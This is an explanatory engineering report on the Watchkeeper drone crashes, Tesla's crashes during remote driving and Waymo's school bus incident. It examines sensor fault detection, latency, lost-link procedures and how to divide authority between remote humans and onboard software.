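The crew could have found the blockage before launch. When they pressurized the probe to simulate forward flight, the indicated airspeed rose slowly by about 10 knots, and it was slow to fall when they released the pressure. The pilots' checklist described this as a sign of a blockage. The pilot remarked on it, but the ground crew member who heard him did not know what it meant, and nobody acted on it. Later, while the crew were outside for a briefing, the ground station recorded rising airspeed and falling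 altitude although the drone was stationary. The procedures required an inspection in this case, but the software left no alert on the screen for when the pilots returned.

After launch, the airspeed reading reached 70 knots against a target of 53. The autopilot pulled the nose up sharply, and the drone stalled. It lost 579 feet before recovering on its own. In a second stall it lost 778 feet and recovered about 150 feet above the ground. The third stall began only 591 feet above the ground, and the drone crashed less than four minutes after launch.

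The ground station detected the first stall and displayed a checklist, but the drone recovered before the pilot had finished it. The pilot then started the checklist for an airspeed failure, which would have made the autopilot compensate for the false reading. The drone stalled again while the pilot was working through it, and a third time soon afterward.

The X200's crew did not have enough time to use the method that could have saved their aircraft. WK042's crew had ten minutes, but no way to fly without the airspeed reading. In both cases, a sign of the blockage had appeared on the screen earlier and then disappeared. A latching alarm, which stays on until someone clears it, would have made either sign harder to miss. The X200's manufacturer planned to add one for ground checks, and the operator gave its pilots more simulator practice with airspeed failures. The alarm is probably the more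 useful change, because a crew on the ground has time to inspect a probe. In the air, even a pilot who knows the checklist well may not have time to complete it, so it would be safer for the autopilot to switch methods automatically when it detects a bad reading.

### Comparing the sensor with a prediction

When voting between probes fails, software can still check the airspeed reading against a prediction based on the aircraft's motion, its engine thrust and the angle of its nose. If the difference, called the residual, stays above a set threshold for long enough, the software raises a fault.

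Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 35 m/s and starts to climb at 5 degrees without adding power. Gravity should slow it by about 0.86 m/s every second, so after four seconds its airspeed should be about 31.6 m/s. If the sensor reads 38 m/s instead, the residual is 6.4 m/s. With a threshold of 4 m/s, the software would reject the reading. WK042's investigators reasoned similarly. They noticed that the recorded airspeed had risen while the nose came up and the engine slowed, and concluded that this was physically impossible.

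Watchkeeper's software already made a check of this kind. It calculated a reference value from the throttle position, engine speed, nose angle and air density, and rejected pressure readings that strayed too far from it. The check had mixed results on earlier flights. On a flight in July 2012, one probe blocked, and investigators found no sign that the software had rejected its readings. Those readings distorted the average enough to make the aircraft pitch up and down, even though the other probe was working. Engineers later changed the rules for rejecting readings. On a flight in January 2016, both probes gave false readings, mostly at different times but briefly together, and the software rejected enough of them to avoid wildly wrong airspeeds.

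However, the software also kept some readings that it should have rejected according to Thales's description of the system. Elbit, which designed the aircraft, had included further conditions that Thales did not know about. The Defence Safety Authority criticized the engineers who had reviewed these flights for looking only for cases in which the software rejected bad readings, and not for cases in which it failed to reject them.

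The software also had no good fallback once it had rejected every reading. It could replace a bad angle-of-attack measurement with an estimate, but it always took airspeed from the probes. When all four pressure readings failed the check, it still flew the aircraft using their average.

The investigators suggested estimating airspeed without the probes, and developed a method that uses GPS and compass heading. It works because the wind's effect on ground speed depends on the direction the aircraft is flying. If an aircraft covers 45 meters of ground per second flying downwind and 25 flying upwind, its airspeed is 35 m/s and the wind speed is 10 m/s. The investigators showed that the method worked on data recorded during Watchkeeper flights. This does not establish that an aircraft could fly safely on the estimate, because errors in an estimate made from recorded data cannot affect how the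 aircraft flies.

### False faults from wind and ice

Wind can make any such prediction wrong. A gust from ahead can raise an aircraft's airspeed from 35 to 40 m/s in a second, while its speed over the ground hardly changes. A prediction based on its motion stays near 35 m/s, so the residual is 5 m/s even though the sensor is right. With a threshold of 4 m/s, the software could reject a good sensor. Raising the threshold to 6 m/s would prevent this, but a blocked probe could then read 5 m/s too high for the rest of the flight without setting off the alarm.

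Waiting before reporting a fault helps software distinguish a gust from a blockage, since most gusts pass within seconds and a blockage can last for minutes. But the X200 lost 579 feet in 12 seconds, so a wait long enough to rule out a gust may delay the warning too much. A short wait also does not help when an aircraft climbs into a layer of steadily stronger wind. The investigators' GPS method has a related weakness, because it works only if the wind stays roughly constant while the aircraft turns.

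Ice adds weight and drag, so the same throttle setting produces less speed. If ice slows an aircraft to 30 m/s while the software still predicts 35, the software may reject a probe that is correctly showing the loss of speed. An estimate based on throttle would therefore be least reliable in the conditions that WK042 was sent to find. Physical damage and strong vertical air currents can make the estimate wrong in similar ways.

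The prediction can also be wrong, so the software should not simply use it in place of the sensor. When the two disagree and it is unclear which is right, the autopilot could hold the nose level, set fairly high power and fly home. The aircraft might then fly somewhat too fast, but that is much safer than flying too slowly and risking a stall.

### WK043: a backup computer in standby

WK043, the second Watchkeeper to crash in 2017, was on a training flight with an Army crew and a civilian instructor on March 24. Pitot probes were not a factor in this crash. The aircraft's flight computer had two sides, A and B. Side A flew the aircraft, while side B received the same sensor data and was supposed to follow side A, ready to take over. If both sides failed, a simpler backup was designed to keep the aircraft straight and level.

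The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) reports that engine warnings began about 11 minutes after takeoff. The indicated engine speed jumped between zero and more than 11,000 revolutions per minute, beyond what the engine could physically do. Readings like these would also make a prediction of airspeed based on engine speed unreliable. The crew sent the aircraft out to sea, inspected it with its own camera and made an urgency call.

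Then side A failed, probably because of a broken fuse or capacitor. The investigators could not determine whether this was related to the engine readings. Control passed to side B, which was still in standby, the mode for an aircraft waiting on the ground. Standby was designed for an idling engine and centered control surfaces, and side B sent no commands to keep the aircraft level. This was a mode error by software, like the false landing of WK006. Less than two minutes after the switch, the crew lost contact as WK043 spiraled down.

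Side B was in standby because it had never received the command to take off. Before the flight, it had no connection to either of the aircraft's two data links. The circuit that chose between the sides could not detect that side B was in standby, because it checked only for a regular "heartbeat" signal, which showed that side B was running but not which mode it was in. Since the heartbeat was present, the circuit did not switch to the straight-and-level backup either.

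The crew heard about the fault before takeoff but did not know what it meant. A technician's test computer displayed two codes, one for each missing connection, and the technician read them out over the radio. The payload operator answered "Roger", and the instructor said that the codes were normal. The technician believed the crew had a list of acceptable codes, and the crew thought these two were acceptable, so none of them thought they were accepting a risk.

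Their belief had some basis, because a 2014 reply to an earlier fault report had said that crews could ignore either code. This was true of each code on its own, since side B could still receive commands through the other link. The reply did not say whether it was safe to ignore both together. A 2013 maintenance procedure called for replacing two components if the codes persisted, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone at West Wales Airport knew about or followed it.

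The investigators had full data for 80 flights from the airport since the start of 2015. One or both codes had appeared on 39 of them, and on 25 flights side B had stayed in standby, leaving the aircraft without a backup. Suppose that each side of the computer fails independently on one flight in 1,000, a rate invented for illustration. With a working backup, both would fail on about one flight in a million. With the backup unavailable on 25 flights in 80, the aircraft would be left with neither side on about 310 flights in a million. Crews would have had little chance of noticing the difference, because a missing backup has no effect until the other side fails, and each uneventful flight would have made the codes seem more harmless.

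The Defence Safety Authority recommended redesigning the system so that it could detect whether the backup was in the right mode. The heartbeat signal could include the mode, for example, and an interlock could block takeoff until both sides had confirmed the command. Technicians could also test more than whether side B was running by putting it in control on the ground and having it move the control surfaces. They would still need to check its mode after takeoff, because a side that works on the ground may miss a later command.

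Side B also had enough information to detect the problem itself. On an earlier flight by WK043, it recorded the same climb and descent as side A while remaining in standby. A rule could make side B leave standby, or hand over to the straight-and-level backup, whenever its height data showed that the aircraft was flying. The rule should require the GPS and air pressure heights to agree, so that one bad reading could not open the throttle of an aircraft parked on the runway.

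## Remote driving and delay: Tesla's robotaxi crashes, 2025–2026

Unlike Watchkeeper's crews, Tesla's remote operators can steer their vehicles by hand. When a robotaxi gets stuck, an operator in Austin or Palo Alto can take control and drive it over a data link. Between July 2025 and August 2026, operators driving this way hit a fence, a barricade, a tree stump, a parked car and a dumpster.

Tesla is unusual in letting remote staff drive its vehicles. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its operators can send guidance to a truck but cannot drive it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave similar answers.

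In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, for when nothing else has freed the car. An operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, though another passage requires the car to be stationary. The car then enforces a limit of 10 mph. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that an operator can promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to recover it.

### Five collisions with stationary objects

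Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Tesla kept its descriptions of these crashes confidential until May 2026, when their release revealed the first two remote-driving crashes.

| Date | Place | Object hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
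| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.40 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | about 1 mph |

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* includes Tesla's account of the fence crash. The car had stopped at the side of a street and would not go on, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, turned left and drove up a curb into the fence. Tesla reported a minor injury, presumably to the monitor, since the car had no passengers.

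In January the monitor asked for help with navigation. According to Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and scraped the car's front left fender and tire on the barricade. The time in the filing is 03:44, so the operator was probably working from pictures taken in the dark.

In May, a remote operator was helping an empty Tesla robotaxi out of a dead-end road in Houston when the car went onto a grassy slope. As the operator tried to recover it, the car struck what Tesla calls a "hidden tree stump" in NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026). The crash became public in July.

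*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two August crashes. In Dallas, the car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV, and it touched the SUV when the operator moved the car forward. In Austin, the operator hit a dumpster while steering the car between it and a utility pole in an alley. Neither car had passengers, and Tesla reported only property damage.

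Companies file these reports only after a crash, so takeovers that went well would not appear in the data. Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision therefore doesn't show how often takeovers lead to crashes. Five crashes could mean anything from a very poor record, if Tesla's operators had taken over 50 times, to one crash in a thousand, if they had taken over 5,000 times. Tesla has not published the number of takeovers, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

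Some evidence still suggests that remote driving is riskier per mile than Tesla's automated driving. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026, and remote drivers were involved in about 12 percent of them. Tesla describes remote driving as rare, and operators probably drove far less than 12 percent of the distance. But they drive in places where the software has got stuck, which are likely to be harder than the average street. Motorhead found no remote-driving crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but those companies do not drive their cars remotely, so the reports are not evidence of their operators' skill.

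Tesla marked the operator as "Remote" in only three of the five crashes, and as "None" in the January filing. It also marked its automated driving system as "verified engaged" in all five, although by its own descriptions a person was driving. A researcher who counted crashes by these codes alone would attribute at least two of them to the software rather than to the operators.

The public records do not establish that delay caused any of the crashes. Neither the January nor the Houston filing gives the latency, the picture quality or the operator's commands, and Tesla's letter has no latency figure. NHTSA also warns that companies' reports may be incomplete or unverified. Tesla logs all remote actions, so it could probably work out how much delay there was and whether it mattered.

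### What a remote driver cannot see or feel

A poor view can explain these crashes at least as well as a slow link can. Drivers in a car judge the distance to a curb partly by moving their heads, which shifts near objects against far ones, and partly by comparing the views from their two eyes. An ordinary camera picture on a flat screen provides neither cue. Wide-angle lenses show more of the surroundings but make nearby objects look smaller and farther away. A narrow view, like that of the Predator's 30-degree camera, avoids this distortion but hides what is to the sides.

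The operator also cannot feel the car tilt on a slope or a tire press against a curb. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* lists this lack of physical feel among the weaknesses of remote driving, along with latency and limited awareness of the surroundings. The operator can hear a scraping fender or a shouted warning only if the car has an outside microphone and the company sends them the sound. Motional's remote staff have the exterior cameras and sensors but no audio from the cabin, while Zoox's staff can hear what the car's microphones pick up.

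A remote driver may also share the software's blind spots. Tesla's automated system has driven into metal chains, a trailer hitch and a wooden pole, all of which are thin or stick out in awkward places. If the cameras did not show these objects clearly, a person looking at the same images might also have missed them. A human backup protects much better against errors of interpretation, such as mistaking a plastic bag for a rock, than against obstacles that no camera can see, such as a hidden stump.

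The operator also needs time to understand the scene. Software connects Tesla's operators to a car only when it needs help, so they start out knowing little about how it got there. They may perform worse at first, as air traffic controllers did after a handover. Starting from a standstill lets a remote driver look around first, which is probably the best feature of Tesla's procedure. This helps only if operators take the time to do so, and a car blocking a street puts them under pressure to hurry.

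Both of the earlier Austin cars carried a monitor who could see the surroundings directly. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel, while the January filing states only that one was present. Tesla's accounts do not mention either monitor trying to warn the operator or stop the car. The monitor and the operator may each have expected the other to deal with the danger.

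### How far a car travels during the delay

Latency affects a remote driver twice. The video shows the road as it was a moment ago, and the driver's commands take time to reach the car. Engineers call each of these a one-way delay, and their sum the round trip. When something appears in front of the car, it takes at least the round trip for the car to respond to the driver.

The distance a car covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, or 4.47 meters per second, a car covers about 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds. The operator's reaction time and the braking distance come on top of that. The following figures assume a 300-millisecond round trip, a driver who reacts in one second, and firm braking at 6 meters per second squared:

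| Speed | During the delay | During the reaction | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | 1.2 m |
| 5 mph | 0.7 m | 2.2 m | 0.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.5 m | 1.7 m | 7.5 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 13.4 m | 15.0 m | 32.4 m |

The first row appears not to add up because of rounding. A driver sitting in the car would need about 6.1 meters to stop from 10 mph, so the delay adds roughly a fifth to that distance.

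Delay is a weak explanation for the slowest crashes. At 0.40 mph, the Dallas car would have moved only about 5 centimeters in 300 milliseconds. That could matter in a very tight gap, but an operator who could judge the gap well would have had little trouble stopping in time. The Houston car would have moved 27 centimeters, and a faster link would not have revealed a hidden stump. Delay could have played a larger part in the crashes at 8 and 9 mph, where the cars would have moved more than a meter. Even in those crashes, the operator might have misjudged the distance, failed to see the object or pressed the wrong control.

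Delay also affects steering. Suppose a car has drifted to one side of an alley and the operator steers it back toward the middle, so that it moves sideways at half a meter per second. If he straightens the wheel when his screen shows the car in the middle, the car will already be past it. With a 300-millisecond round trip, it will overshoot by 15 centimeters. He then has to correct in the other direction, and may overshoot again. Operators can learn to straighten early if the delay is constant, but this is harder when the delay varies from one second to the next.

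### Experiments with delayed control

Neumeier and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, tested the effect of delay on 28 people in a driving simulator. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. Participants also became less confident in remote driving during the study. Variation in the delay did not consistently harm their performance, perhaps because it was small compared with the delay itself.

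Markey's office cites this study as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment measured driving performance in a simulator and did not find a delay at which real crashes begin. The safe delay must also depend on the car's speed and how much room it has. A car moving at 2 mph in an empty parking lot would travel less than a meter during a one-second delay, but 200 milliseconds could be too much at 30 mph behind a braking truck.

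People can cope with much longer delays if they stop between movements. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had people operate a remote mechanical hand with delays of a second or more. The participants learned to make a small movement and wait to see the result before making the next, which was slow but kept them from repeatedly overshooting. Tesla's operators can work in a similar way, using a command that nudges the car a short distance forward or backward at low speed. Delay hardly matters if each nudge ends in a stop and the car checks its path before moving. A series of nudges seems safer than continuous driving for a car wedged between a truck and an SUV, though the operator still has to judge the gap.

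### The companies' latency figures

The companies gave Markey's office figures for one-way delays, not all in the same form. The round-trip delays below are double those figures, except for Motional's, which is the sum of its delays in the two directions.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Approximate round trip | Worst one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 500 ms |
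| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 300 ms | no figure |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | 500 ms | no figure |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | no figure |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms to the car | 380 ms | no figure |
| Zoox | no figure | no figure | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The difference between one-way and round-trip delay can change the conclusion. Waymo's one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US staff, when doubled, reaches the 300 milliseconds at which the simulator drivers got worse. Motional's two figures show that doubling can also mislead. Video contains far more data than a command and takes longer to compress and send, so if a company reported only the delay for commands, that figure would be less than half the round trip.

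Typical delays are also a poor guide to safety. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. May Mobility has the shortest typical delay in the table, but its worst case is several times as long. If messages to and from the car were both that slow, a car driven remotely at 10 mph would travel 4.5 meters before the operator could make it respond to a hazard, even if he reacted instantly.

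Of the seven companies, Tesla most needs to measure its latency, because only its operators drive the cars remotely. Delay matters less for the others because the onboard system keeps driving while it waits for advice and is supposed to check that advice against the current scene, although a Waymo car followed a wrong answer past a school bus in 2026. Waymo also reports that a request for advice takes seconds on average, including the operator's review, so cutting 100 milliseconds from the link would barely change the total.

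Waymo argues in its letter that the network route affects latency much more than distance does, since its two US centers are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas staff have a longer delay. Both are partly right. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the Philippines are roughly 11,000 kilometers from California. A direct cable would therefore add about 55 milliseconds each way, just over half of the 100-millisecond gap between the US and overseas delays. Better equipment could reduce the rest.

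### When the link drops

At first, a car cannot distinguish a long delay from a lost link, because it receives nothing in either case. Its designers have to choose how long it should wait before it acts. With a timeout of half a second, a remotely driven car at 10 mph travels 2.2 meters without guidance before it starts to brake. With a timeout of two seconds, it travels 8.9 meters. A shorter timeout reduces the risk of a miss, in which the car keeps driving after the link is lost, but makes a false alarm more likely, in which the car stops for a brief gap in the signal. An unnecessary stop is a nuisance in an alley and a hazard in traffic.

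The car should also reject commands that arrive too late. The Predator that veered off a runway in 2015 executed a rudder command that got through when its link briefly returned. If each command carries the time it was sent, the vehicle can discard any older than, say, half a second. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, although its staff only suggest or approve driving choices.

Once a vehicle determines that it has lost the link, it follows a lost-link procedure, which for a driverless car means trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora's trucks should pull off the freeway if nobody answers a request for help.

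These procedures require a car that can still drive itself. A remotely driven car may lose its connection in the place where its software could not proceed, and then braking may be its only option. In its letter, Tesla mentions that the car checks the connection's quality before accepting commands, but not what the car does if the connection fails partway through a maneuver. At 10 mph, stopping is usually the best choice, but it is a bad one if the operator was moving the car off railroad tracks.

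A car that stops successfully may still be in danger if it is partly in a lane of a high-speed road. Waymo has built a tool for this situation that lets an operator from its US-based response team prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so when they lose their control link they typically follow a preset route, as the Predator B at Nogales was meant to do, and eventually land or return to base if the crew cannot reconnect. On August 2, 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a later model of the Navy's unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from Webster Field in Maryland. It should have returned to the airfield by itself, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. About half an hour later, the operators restored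 the link through another ground station and ordered the aircraft back. It landed safely. The Navy blamed a software problem.

The Fire Scout's crew had made no mistake when the link failed, and could do nothing until it returned. Like the standby mode of WK043's backup computer, the fault was a latent failure that could stay hidden through any number of normal flights, because the software ran the procedure only when the link was down. Testers can find such a fault by cutting the link on purpose at different points in the mission, first in a simulator and then in flight over empty water or land. A second ground station is also worth having, as it restored control here, but it can't help if the fault is in the aircraft's own radio.

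### Speed limits and predictive displays

A speed limit is the simplest protection for remote driving. Cutting the limit from 10 to 5 mph halves the distance covered during a delay and reduces the energy of an impact by three-quarters. Tesla's limit did not prevent the five crashes, which all happened below 10 mph, but it probably kept the damage small. The only reported injury came at 8 mph. A limit of 2 or 3 mph would suit most of the maneuvers Tesla describes, such as getting a car out of an alley, because they rarely require speed. The exception is moving a car that is blocking fast traffic, since doing so slowly also has risks.

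A predictive display is designed to compensate for the delay. The computer uses the last picture and the commands the operator has sent since to draw an outline of where the car should be when his next command arrives. At 10 mph with a 300-millisecond round trip, the outline would appear about 1.3 meters ahead of the car's position in the picture. The operator can straighten the wheel when the outline reaches the middle of the lane, and the overshoot should largely disappear.

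The display is only as accurate as its prediction, so if a tire slips on wet grass, the car will not be where the outline is. It is more useful for steering than for detecting hazards. It cannot predict a child who steps into the road during the delay, and it would not have shown the stump in Houston. If the problem in the Austin alley was judging the width of the car, a simpler aid might have helped more, such as colored lines marking the car's edges on the camera picture.

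### Onboard collision checks and duplicate networks

An onboard collision check avoids the delay of remote driving because the car measures the distance and brakes on its own. If it responds in a tenth of a second, it can stop from 10 mph in about 2.1 meters, compared with 7.5 meters for the remote driver. Every object in the five crashes was stationary, which should make the check easier. Tesla's letter describes a "safety envelope" of limits on remote commands, including speed and acceleration, but its examples do not include a check for obstacles.

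One weakness of the check is that it may rely on the same cameras as the operator and the driving software, so all three could miss an object hidden from those cameras, which would be a common-cause failure. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped with some of the automated system's own low-speed collisions. Short-range sensors near the bumper might detect a dumpster that the cameras show poorly, though perhaps not a stump in long grass.

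The other weakness is false alarms. The operator has often taken over because the software has stopped the car, and it may have stopped for a harmless branch misidentified as a wall. If the same software can block the operator's commands, the car stays stuck. An override is necessary, but Watchkeeper's master override shows how much damage a broad one can do. A safer override would apply only to one object the operator has marked on the screen, for one short movement at walking pace or less, while the check still protects the rest of the car.

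To guard against lost links and very long delays, a car can send the same data through two cellular networks, and the receiver uses whichever copy arrives first. If each connection fails 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both will be down only 0.01 percent of the time. But the two networks may share a tower, a cable or a power supply, and a crowded stadium can overload both, so engineers should measure how often the connections fail together on the actual routes. Several of the robotaxi companies also have more than one operations center, which keeps the service going if a building loses power but doesn't help a car in an underground garage with no signal.

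For Tesla's crashes, the collision check looks more promising than the duplicate network. It would work whether the operator misjudged a gap, pressed the wrong pedal or saw delayed video. A duplicate network would help only if the connection was at fault, and nothing in the public record shows that it was.

### Rules in Germany, the UK and California

Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 1, 2025, under an ordinance for a five-year trial. Companies need approval for both the vehicle and the area where it operates. Approving the area lets regulators ask about network coverage on particular streets, which a general license for the vehicle would not.

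British law is less settled. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales found no express ban on driving a car from beyond the driver's line of sight. It recommended prohibiting this unless a safety driver is in the car or the company has special permission. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not resolve this, because under the Act a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A car that had been driving itself therefore stops meeting the definition when a remote driver takes over.

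California regulates remote staff through the permits that companies need to test driverless cars. The state requires training for remote operators, and Nuro reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the company's California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits. When the companies answered Markey in early 2026, the rules allowed, but did not require, remote operators to be able to drive the car, and set no maximum latency.

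All five of Tesla's remote-driving crashes took place in Texas. According to Markey's office, no federal standards govern remote assistance, and no research has identified how much latency would make it dangerous. Each company has in effect chosen its own limit. A rule could set a maximum round-trip delay for each speed and require companies to record the delay, the video and the operator's commands whenever a person drives remotely. Investigators could then determine whether delay contributed to a crash like the one in Austin in July 2025, instead of inferring it from the car's speed and what it hit.

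## A remote assistant's wrong answer: the Waymo school bus incident, 2026

Waymo's remote assistants can give a car wrong information, but they can't drive it into a fence, as Tesla's operators did, because they do not steer. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus, received a wrong answer from an assistant and drove past the bus while children were boarding. The car hit nobody. The NTSB is investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

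### Six vehicles pass a bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended from its left side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a turn lane, but no median, so oncoming drivers also had to stop.

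1. The Waymo car, eastbound with nobody inside, is the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars pass the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The stopped Waymo car sends remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passes the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
6. The Waymo car drives past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it does the same.

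The account gives only the order of events, not their times, so the prompt may have gone out before all three westbound cars had passed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey goes slightly further by saying the car relied on the assistant's answer. That is very likely, since the car stayed put until the answer came, but it is an inference.

### What the assistant may have seen

The NTSB's account does not describe the assistant's screen or include the assistant's explanation, so any reason for the "No" is a guess. Bad weather is unlikely, because the morning was clear. The viewing angle was probably good too, because the NTSB's account places the car facing the opposite direction from the bus, on the side where the stop arms were. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) instead reports that the car stopped behind the bus.

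The assistant's view may still have been poor. Three cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus, and any of them could have hidden the stop arms for a moment. If the assistant was looking at a still picture, it could have been taken between flashes of the bus's lights, when they look switched off.

The wording of the prompt could also have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A "No" could mean that the assistant did not think it was a school bus, thought the signals were off, or could not see any signals. It could also have been a slip, in which the assistant knew the right answer but pressed the wrong button. The NTSB does not state in its account whether "can't tell" was an option.

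Four cars had illegally passed the bus by the time the assistant answered. If the assistant saw them, they may have misled the assistant into thinking the bus was not loading, because on most streets traffic moving freely past a parked vehicle is a fairly good sign that other drivers may pass it too.

Habit may also explain the wrong answer. If most of these prompts concern parked buses with their lights off, "No" is nearly always right, and an assistant may come to expect it, as an operator comes to expect false alarms. Nobody outside Waymo can check this, because the company does not disclose how often its cars ask for help.

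A better prompt would ask the two questions separately, offer "can't tell" as an answer and keep the car stopped if the assistant chose it. It could also show the last few seconds of video with the side of the bus enlarged, which would deal with both a passing car and a strobe caught between flashes. Requiring the assistant to confirm any answer that releases the car could guard against slips. Each of these changes adds a few seconds, which matters little when the car is already stationary.

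### An answer the car could not check

All seven companies that Markey questioned assured him that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". May Mobility's system must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it, and Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so, according to the companies' letters. Waymo told the senator that its car can also reject suggestions and that the onboard system remains the "primary, real-time authority" for safe operation, The Star reported.

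Markey's office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances, and it does, though more for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path around a parked truck, the car can measure whether the path is clear and reject it if a cyclist is there. If the car requests help with whether a bus's signals are active, presumably its software could not determine that itself, so it has much less to check the answer against. The car may well have confirmed that no child was in its path before it moved, but that check would not have stopped it from passing the bus illegally.

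The software did not have to treat the answer as final, however. It could have combined the answer with its own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are on at 90 percent, and that assistants answer this question wrongly 5 percent of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32

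The answer should greatly lower the software's estimate of the chance that children are boarding, but that chance is still nearly one in three, so the car should stay stopped. If the estimate had started at 50 percent, it would be 5 percent after a "No", which is still high for a maneuver that could kill a child. A single answer from a fairly reliable person is therefore weak grounds for ending a well-justified stop.

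The software's level of confidence on January 12 is not public. The software may have rated the signals as probably off and stopped only as a precaution. But the stop arms stayed out as the car drove past, and the car's view of them should have improved as it got closer. A system that kept checking after receiving the assistant's answer would have had another chance to stop before reaching the bus.

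### Four ways to divide authority

A company can give the last word to the assistant or to the software, or require some form of agreement between them. These are four possible rules for a car that has stopped near a school bus:

- The assistant decides, and the car follows the answer whatever the software's own estimate.
- The software may veto. The assistant's answer stands unless the software is sure that the signals are on.
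- The safer answer wins. The software's best guess counts even when it is unsure, and the car stays if either the software or the assistant puts the signals as on.
- Both must agree to proceed. The car moves only if the assistant answers that the signals are off and the software is sure of it.

The last three rules differ only when the software's confidence is low, which is also when it is most likely to request help. Waymo's description of its system is closest to the veto.

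To compare the rules, suppose that cars stop and ask about 1,000 buses with their signals on and 1,000 with their signals off. The assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time in both cases. When the answer arrives, the software's estimates are as follows. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Software's estimate | Signals really on | Signals really off |
|---|---|---|
| Surely on | 400 | 50 |
| Probably on | 400 | 150 |
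| Probably off | 150 | 400 |
| Surely off | 50 | 400 |

If the assistant's errors are independent of the software's, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Illegal passes, of 1,000 | Needless waits, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's best guess, no assistant | 200 | 200 |
| Assistant decides | 20 | 20 |
| Software may veto | 12 | 69 |
| Safer answer wins | 4 | 216 |
| Both must agree to proceed | 1 | 608 |

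Following the assistant's answers cuts both kinds of error by nine-tenths. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) acknowledges that remote assistants may be an important form of redundancy. The other three rules catch some of the assistant's remaining errors but make cars wait needlessly. The veto adds about 6 needless waits for each illegal pass it prevents. Moving from the veto to "safer answer wins" adds about 18 for each further pass prevented, and requiring both to agree adds about 130 more for each one after that.

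Requiring the software and the assistant to agree also defeats much of the purpose of asking the assistant. An assistant could never release a car whose software was uncertain, so a car behind a parked bus might wait until the bus left or someone came to collect the car.

"Safer answer wins" looks like the best of the four for school buses. A bus that is loading will usually leave within a minute or two, so the wait is short. A needless wait behind a parked bus can last much longer, but the software can check again every few seconds and send the question to a second assistant if the doubt persists. For a question with less at stake, such as whether a plastic bag in the road is a rock, the veto would probably be enough, because a wrong answer might ruin a tire.

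The figures for illegal passes are optimistic because the assistant sees the street through the car's own cameras, so a blocked view can mislead both the assistant and the software. If half of the assistant's 20 wrong answers come from blocked views that also lead the software to rate the signals as probably off, "safer answer wins" would allow 12 illegal passes instead of 4. A second assistant looking at the same blocked view would not help much. A few more seconds of video might help, since the car blocking the view will usually have moved.

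### The software fault behind the recall

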